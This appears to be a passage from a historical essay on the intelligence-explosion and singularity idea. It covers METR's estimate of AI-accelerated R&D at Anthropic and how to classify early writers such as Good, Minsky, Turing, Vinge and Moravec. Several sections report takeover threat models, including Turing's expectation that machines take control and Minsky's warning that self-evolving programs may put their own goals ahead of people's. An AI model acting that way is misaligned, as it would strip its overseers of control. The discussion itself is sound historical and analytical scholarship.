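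In November, METR published newer evidence from inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported for an earlier model a few months before.

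If that doubling is real and the newer model scores less than about five points above the earlier one, the gain per point exceeds the 15% threshold. But the figures come from informal polls, and research as a whole speeds up less than the people who do it, because it also needs computing power for experiments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that the estimate covers "well specified tasks" and that METR's own team partly disagreed about the findings.

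A doubled growth rate is also consistent with very different futures. In Moravec's mixed equation of 1999, the rate doubles when computers contribute as much as people, and growth becomes infinite one original doubling time later. In the loop with a strength of 0.56, a doubling is close to the most that the feedback can produce. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to know whether growth keeps accelerating once outside inputs stop growing, and those inputs are still growing. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, points out that AI companies have enormously increased the computing power they use to *run* models for research, which METR's remark about training compute does not cover. The essay compares this to smiths using iron tools to make more iron, and finds almost no evidence of AI that designs its successor alone.

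Cunningham and colleagues describe several ways an acceleration could begin and then fade, a pattern they call a growth spurt. AI might improve one part of the training process so much that the other parts become the bottleneck. Some improvements also have a low ceiling. For example, a program that already uses its chips at 50% efficiency can at most double its efficiency. Better algorithms may help only on larger computers, in which case progress would stall if computing power stopped growing. Finally, AI might improve rapidly at research tasks with results that are easy to check, but much more slowly at the work that matters to the wider economy. The feedback loop would then sustain itself inside the laboratories without producing superhuman AI.

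## How to classify writers who came before the word

Definitions and equations apply to claims, but people usually want to classify the writers who made them. A historian can decide whether someone who wrote before the 1980s was a singularity thinker by looking at what the writer claimed, whom the writer influenced, or which community the writer belonged to and the story it tells about the future. These criteria often give different answers. Good described an intelligence explosion, but a well-known study of the singularity as a religious story leaves him off its list of authors. The same study includes Minsky because of his 1994 article, though no machine in that article clearly improves another.

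### What the texts claim

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) writes that the early AI researchers believed human-level AI was imminent but "mostly did not contemplate the possibility of greater-than-human AI", as if imagining a human-level machine had used up their capacity to speculate. He adds that they mostly didn't consider that their work might be dangerous either.

The remark is about superhuman AI of any kind, so a pioneer who expected human engineers to build it slowly, as in forecast B, would be an exception to it.

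It is unclear whether Good is an exception, because Bostrom introduces him as a mathematician and wartime codebreaker and then contrasts the AI pioneers with him. Bostrom also quotes Good's argument and suggests that he may have been the first to state its essentials. Anyone who counts Good as a pioneer can date his idea to before his 1965 paper. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, quotes a 1959 paper in which Good said that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then "clearly occur". Good thought this might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race.

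Minsky is a much clearer exception because he helped organise the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that launched the field. By 1966 he had forecast intellectually superior machines and doubted whether people could control them, so he is an exception to both of Bostrom's claims. Alan Turing is another exception, since Muehlhauser quotes him as writing in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

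These examples show that some pioneers thought about superhuman machines, but they don't refute the word "mostly". The timeline includes only people who had a relevant idea, so it can't show how many had none. Bostrom counts ten scientists at the Dartmouth meeting. If only Minsky expected superhuman machines, then nine of the ten did not, and "mostly" would be correct. Simon's forecasts also support Bostrom, because they stop at or just below the human range.

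A bigger difficulty is that "contemplate" refers to what people thought, but historians can read only what those people published. A historian who read only Minsky's 1967 forecast would not know that he had written about superhuman machines a year earlier. Bostrom's remark is probably a fair generalisation about what the pioneers published, but it is a poor guide to any one of them.

Bostrom replaces the word "singularity" with more precise terms because people have used it in too many senses. Historians can likewise report that a writer describes a self-improvement loop, gives no date and doubts that people will stay in control, without deciding whether that writer was a singularity thinker.

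Classifying by content can still mislead if a historian joins ideas that the writer kept apart. In lectures in 1949, which Muehlhauser also quotes, von Neumann said that automata below a critical level of complexity can only produce simpler automata. Above that level, the process can become "explosive", with each automaton producing others that are more complex and have "higher potentialities". Muehlhauser thinks this comes very close to an intelligence explosion. Ulam's memoir also connects von Neumann with the word "singularity", but Ulam's sentence about the singularity doesn't mention automata, and the lectures don't connect automata with a singularity. The lectures are also about complexity, which is not the same as intelligence, so the two texts together don't show that von Neumann had the whole modern idea.

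### Who influenced whom

Citations are the easiest evidence of influence to check, and Vinge's 1993 essay has an annotated list of sources. Vinge cites Moravec's *Mind Children* twice, once for the hardware trend behind his own thirty-year forecast and once for the date when hardware would match the brain. Most participants at a 1992 workshop agreed with Moravec that this was ten to forty years away, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's range for superhuman intelligence, 2005 to 2030, is almost the same.

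Vinge quotes Good on how the runaway would happen and draws on Moravec for the date. He also suggests that a strongly superhuman mind would be a collection of parts, some of them very competent, and cites Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*, which describes a mind as a collection of simpler parts.

Vinge can't have taken the basic idea from *Mind Children*, which came out in 1988, five years after his piece in *Omni*. He may have read Moravec's 1978 article about transferring minds to computers, since it appeared in *Analog*, a science-fiction magazine that had published a story by Vinge in 1966. But he doesn't cite the article in his 1993 essay.

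Vinge also influenced Moravec, who in 1999 named his growth equations after Vinge's singularity and kept a copy of Vinge's essay on his web pages. In his 2005 talk, Vinge gave Moravec's book *Robot* and Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* as examples of a soft takeoff. Vinge, the word's main populariser, thus counted Moravec as someone who had described the singularity, though in a slow form.

Minsky's connection with Vinge goes back at least to 1984, when he wrote an afterword to *True Names*, Vinge's 1981 story about people who enter a computer network under false identities. Most of the afterword is about how people use symbols to deal with things they don't understand. Minsky predicts in the *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"* (Minsky 1984) that people will stop writing detailed programs and instead describe what they want to large, intelligent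 programs, which will write the code.

Minsky warns that a program that chooses its own methods may misinterpret a person's goals, and that the person may notice too late. People may also deceive themselves about what they want. He says the "ultimate risk" comes when people design programs that make themselves more and more powerful through learning and "self-evolution". A slight accident of careless design would then be enough for the machines to put their own goals ahead of ours. His examples include HAL, the computer in Arthur C. Clarke's *2001*, and the Mailman, the villain of *True Names*.

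The passage describes a self-improvement loop and a loss of control, without using the word "singularity" or making any claim about speed. Minsky had written about self-improving programs fifteen years before *True Names* appeared, so he didn't need Vinge for these ideas. Another copy, *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, includes a note that Minsky "considerably revised" the web version, so the wording of the printed afterword may differ.

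In his 1994 article, Minsky borrowed Moravec's term "mind-children" and the idea of machines as descendants, but not the self-improvement loop. A borrowed phrase can therefore show that one writer had read another without showing that they made the same forecast.

Writers can influence one another without being cited. Geraci writes in *Engineering Prophecies* that Clarke and other science-fiction writers influenced Moravec, and that Kurzweil adopted and popularised Moravec's vision. Clarke's article in *Playboy* had quoted Minsky's 1966 article, so an idea could have passed from Minsky through Clarke to Moravec, and then back to Minsky as "mind-children". This route is plausible, but nobody has shown that Moravec read Clarke's article.

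The main weakness of influence as a test is that people can influence a theory they reject. Many singularity forecasts depend on Moore's law, but Gordon Moore did not believe there would be a singularity. Vinge cites Roger Penrose and John Searle, who argued against thinking machines, and Gunther Stent, who forecast the end of progress. A test based on influence alone would classify all of them as singularity thinkers.

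Tracing influence is more useful for finding out whether people reached an idea independently. Muehlhauser gave this as one reason for making his timeline when a reader asked whether it had been worth the effort. If several people work out the same argument without reading one another, that is modest evidence that it follows naturally from what they knew. Good and Minsky might be an example. Minsky's article came out a year after Good's famous paper, but his self-improvement loop starts from a different point.

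### The singularity as a religious story

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, classifies writers by the kind of story they tell. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he finds three main elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of people so that they can live there in purified bodies. He argues that popular science books about robots and AI repeat these elements and give them the authority of science.

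The main texts in Geraci's *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010) are two books by Moravec, *Mind Children* and *Robot*, and two by Kurzweil, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and *The Singularity Is Near*. Geraci lists Minsky's 1994 article among the supporting texts, along with works by Kevin Warwick, Hugo de Garis and, to a lesser extent, David Levy. He compares them with ancient works such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation.

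| Feature | Ancient apocalyptic texts | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil forces make good people suffer | Bodies make people learn slowly, forget quickly and die |
| The new world | God's purified kingdom | Cyberspace, and later a universe that thinks |
| The new body | Glorified and angelic | A robot at first, then only software |
| The dead | Resurrection | Detailed simulations of past people |
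| Why it is sure to happen | God's plan | Evolution and technological progress |

The parallels are close, and there is more direct evidence in Kurzweil's case. Geraci points out that Kurzweil called this work a "spiritual quest" and wrote about the need for a new religion. Geraci also interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and devotees of the online world Second Life for his 2010 book, *Apocalyptic AI*.

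Geraci goes further and says these beliefs result from the Jewish and Christian apocalyptic ideas that pervade Western culture. His evidence for this claim is weaker. He compares the West with Japan, where Shinto and Buddhism allow objects to be sacred. Shinto priests performed rituals when factories introduced their first industrial robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori said that robots have the Buddha-nature. The comparison shows that a culture can welcome robots without expecting them to save anyone from death. But Japan and the United States differ in many ways besides religion, and Moravec could have found most of these ideas in science fiction. People in many cultures fear death, so they may also invent similar hopes independently. Geraci and Robinson mention an earlier scholar, Noreen Herzfeld, who thought the advocates of digital immortality were at odds with most Christian promises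 of transcendence.

Geraci's three criteria do not include an intelligence explosion, or anything else about how machines become intelligent or who designs them. He reports that these authors expect machine intelligence to surpass people "very rapidly", but he explains the speed by exponential trends such as Moore's law, not by machines that redesign themselves. The omission makes sense because he is comparing the books with texts in which God brings about the new world, and a self-improvement loop has no obvious counterpart in those texts.

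His label therefore covers different texts from the strict definition. Good's argument is not Apocalyptic AI, and neither is a version of forecast C in which machines redesign themselves but nobody gains a new body or a longer life. A forecast that people will live forever inside computers qualifies even if human engineers do all the work. Geraci lists the 1994 article in which Minsky looks forward to replacing the brain, but not the 1966 article in which he describes the loop. A forecast doesn't have to include uploading, since Geraci includes Warwick, who expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies.

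Like the ancient prophets, these authors expect the great change soon, but their expectation has a more ordinary explanation than apocalyptic belief. Bostrom notes that forecasters of radical change often choose a date about twenty years away, which is near enough to attract attention and far enough off for unknown breakthroughs to happen. Twenty years may also be about as long as the forecaster's remaining career, which limits the embarrassment if the forecast fails. Geraci's approach explains well why some forecasts attract followers and include the resurrection of the dead, which no argument about computer design requires.

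### Whether the likeness counts against the forecast

In 2008 the journalist John Horgan called the singularity a religious vision rather than a scientific one. But a forecast can resemble a religious hope and still be true. People prayed for protection from smallpox for centuries before vaccination eliminated it. Kurzweil answers such critics similarly, saying that he bases his forecasts on data about computing.

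In 2010 Geraci mostly avoided this dispute by arguing that the religious content of these books matters because the books shape public discussion and robotics funding, whether or not their predictions are accurate. On that view, the objection is correct but doesn't affect his project.

Geraci later made a stronger claim in *Engineering Prophecies*, where he writes that the connections with religious prophecy "call into question the likelihood" of transcendent machines and immortal robot bodies, because no apocalyptic vision has come true so far. This argument from track record depends on putting Moravec's forecasts in the same class as the old prophecies, though they share a kind of hope rather than a method. The record is also a little biased, since no historians would be left to record a prophecy that had correctly predicted the end of the world.

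Geraci concedes much of this. He accepts that measurable progress in computing is at least more promising evidence than a vision in the night. He then objects that trends can't allow for surprises or economic realities, and that exponential growth can't last. These objections deserve an answer, but they would apply equally to a forecast that didn't resemble religion. He also doubted that software that suggests email replies was a meaningful step towards godlike machines. That example is now dated, because AI researchers use language models for much of their own work.

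The likeness does give some reason to suspect wishful thinking, and so to ask for better evidence. This suspicion applies mainly to the parts of a forecast that people want to be true, such as digital immortality, and much less to Minsky's warnings about losing control.

### Condorcet and a story from 1932

Loose labels also make it easy to find singularity thinkers in the distant past. Mahendra Prasad argued in *AI Magazine* that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, was the first to propose an intelligence explosion and to model it mathematically. Condorcet died in 1794, about 150 years before the first electronic computers, so he presumably meant human intelligence.

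Human knowledge can feed on itself, as better-taught people make discoveries and then teach the next generation better still. A forecast of such growth is close to D, and it may be a singularity claim if accelerating change is enough. But it lacks the machines in Good's argument. It is closer to the "teaching explosion" in the parody that Chalmers reported, where the capacity of the human brain limits the process. Calling both this growth and Good's process an "intelligence explosion" hides the difference that Good's argument depends on.

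The claim about John W. Campbell is vaguer. Some readers find a description of the technological singularity in his 1932 story "The Last Evolution". Muehlhauser instead lists the story beside an 1863 article by the novelist Samuel Butler about machines as a threat to humanity. Butler wrote that people were creating their own successors by giving machines more power every day, and that "in the course of ages" humans would become the inferior race. This is forecast B on a very long timescale, with people doing the engineering. The timeline's first entry for a full intelligence explosion is Good's 1959 paper.

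Neither label shows whether the machines in Campbell's story design better machines, or how quickly. The label "singularity" also doesn't show that the story influenced anyone. Vinge lists neither Campbell nor Condorcet among his sources. Campbell may have influenced him in another way, since he edited *Analog* when it published Vinge's story in 1966, but that has no bearing on what Campbell wrote in 1932.

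With definitions this loose, the first singularity thinker could be Condorcet, Butler, Campbell, von Neumann or Good, and the date can move by more than 160 years depending on how the term is read. Describing what a writer forecast takes only a few more words than applying the label. Butler, for example, forecast machines superior to people, expected people to build them, and thought it would take ages.
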